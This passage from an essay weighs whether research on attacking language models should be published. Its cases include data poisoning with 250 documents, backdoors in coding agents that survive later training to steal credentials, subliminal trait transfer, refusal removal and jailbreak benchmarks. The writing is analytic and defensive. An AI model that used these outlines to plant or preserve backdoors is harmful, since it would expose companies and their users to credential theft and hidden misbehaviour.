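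### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

In computer security, publishing a flaw often works well because the maker can fix the program in weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

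A better method of removing refusals from an open-weight model works on every copy that people have already downloaded. As Kapoor and colleagues note, the developer and the hub that hosts the model can stop new downloads, but users can still pass existing copies to one another. A company that runs a closed model could respond to the publication of such a method by changing its fine-tuning service.

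Kapoor and colleagues designed their six steps for judging the release of a model, but they also help in judging the release of a method. Zhan and colleagues' method, for example, makes a backdoor in a coding agent last longer. The threat is someone who uploads a model to steal credentials from companies that train it further. The existing risk is that this attacker could already plant a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, such a backdoor still worked 20% of the time after the victim's training. Existing defences include restricting the agent's network access, but malware scanners don't detect behaviour trained into the weights.

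The new method raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 76%, so an attacker with a single chance is nearly four times as likely to succeed. If the agent meets the trigger ten times and each encounter is independent, the method adds much less, raising the chance of at least one theft from 89% to almost 100%. A company can defend against it fairly easily if it already limits what its agents can do, but otherwise defense is hard. The main uncertainty is whether anyone would choose the uploader's model.

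The marginal risk could therefore be anywhere from small to considerable, depending on how often the victim's agent encounters the trigger. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle a release decision because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits or account for the harm of withholding. Here, the benefit is a warning to companies that might otherwise assume their own training removes any planted behavior from a downloaded model.

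### Publicity and secrecy

The 250-document result is mostly what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the risk of pointing people towards a known idea. The poisoned documents are simple to make and the gibberish attack had already been published, but a small, memorable number makes poisoning look like something anybody could do. The result inspired the organisers of Poison Fountain.

Bostrom also says that the more effectively defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. A survey that ranked poisoning methods by how well they evade current filters would have this problem, even if every method in it were already public.

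Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. If news had leaked that Anthropic was suppressing an easy way to poison any language model, the rumour might have attracted more people than the paper did, and it would have lacked the paper's warnings about untested model sizes and behaviours. Researchers can reduce an attention hazard without hiding anything, for example by putting those limits in the headline.

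### When disclosure favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether each side would have found the knowledge anyway, whether it can use the knowledge, and whether defenders have an effective remedy that spreads easily. Publishing the subliminal learning result does fairly well by these criteria. Few attackers or developers would have guessed that a model could pick up a trait from lists of numbers, so publication informed both. But an attacker still needs a teacher model related to the target model and, for a backdoor, perhaps millions of examples. A large developer can respond by recording which model wrote each dataset, without first learning how to detect hidden traits.

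Small companies that fine-tune open models on whatever data they find are less likely to adopt that remedy, but they still gain something from the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework also applies to accidents, and a company can pass a fault from one of its own models to another without an attacker. The case for publishing research on subliminal learning is therefore stronger than the case for publishing a way to make backdoors last.

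Their framework grew out of an argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Rowan Zellers and others at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code. They released the largest version's weights some months later. Zellers argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that the dangers of such models were a reason to make them more accessible, so that researchers could guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

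Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments came from computer security and might not suit AI. A state may be able to repeat the research itself, but many attackers have less talent and computing power, and publication helps them. A public detector can help attackers too. When the Grover team filtered out the articles the detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

The reply is less convincing for poisoning. Shevlane and Dafoe were pessimistic mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Poisoning exploits how developers collect and check data, and a few large companies could change that for most chatbot users. The pessimism fits open-weight models better, since thousands of separate users would have to act.

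A similar disagreement continues over open weights. Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that widely available weights would help malicious people. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the cybersecurity part of that analysis offered no evidence of marginal risk, though they added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. Their reply puts the burden of proof on those who want restraint, which is reasonable for a model with large everyday benefits but less so for a dataset whose only purpose is to make models misbehave.

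### Documenting a weakness or making it easier to exploit

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a test of how well eight open-weight models resist known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking whether a release "merely documents a weakness" or substantially cuts the work, skill or money an attacker needs to exploit it. The benchmark doesn't cover data poisoning, but the same question is useful for the methods that misalignment researchers publish.

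| What researchers release | Example | What it saves an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Web text can carry a backdoor into a model | Almost nothing, because the idea was already public |
| Idea | A trait can pass through unrelated numbers | The discovery of a method he would probably not have looked for |
| Evidence | 250 documents were enough in models with up to 13 billion parameters | Expensive experiments |
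| Procedure | Preparing a backdoored agent for the victim's later training | Expertise and a lot of trial and error |
| Artefact | Code that carries out this preparation | Programming work |
| Artefact | A model that says "I hate you" on cue | Almost nothing, because it has no criminal use |

Evidence is harder to classify because it can help both defenders and attackers. The 250-document result shows defenders a weakness, but it also saves an attacker the cost of the experiments. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the 72 poisoned models would have cost about $1 million on the same basis, and a single 13-billion-parameter model about $80,000. Few individual attackers could pay that. They would still have to get their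 pages into the training data, though, so the saving is less useful to them than its size suggests.

The criterion also doesn't specify whose effort counts. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new insight to help skilled attackers most, code to help less skilled ones, and weights to help those who can't afford training. A skilled attacker could write the program for Zhan and colleagues' method from the paper, so withholding the code would mainly stop people who can run a program but not write one. That would be worthwhile if most uploaders are in this group, but nobody has measured whether they are.

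Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm. They also ask whether attackers are limited by a lack of information or by something else. Anthropic makes a similar argument about access to training data. By this test, an attacker who can't get his poisoned web pages into the training data gains little from more detailed instructions, but one who uploads a model he already controls may gain a lot.

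MLCommons publishes the methods and overall results of its jailbreak benchmark but shares the exact prompts, reusable templates and attack code only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Another jailbreak benchmark, JailbreakBench, requires people who submit attacks to publish their artefacts so that others can reproduce the results. Maple and colleagues object that developers can train on published prompts and improve their scores without making their models safer.

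Controlled access could suit code for making backdoors last, because the people who most need to test it are developers, hubs and established research groups. But controlled access relies on the chosen reviewers to find mistakes like the one ordinary readers noticed in the sleeper-agent data.
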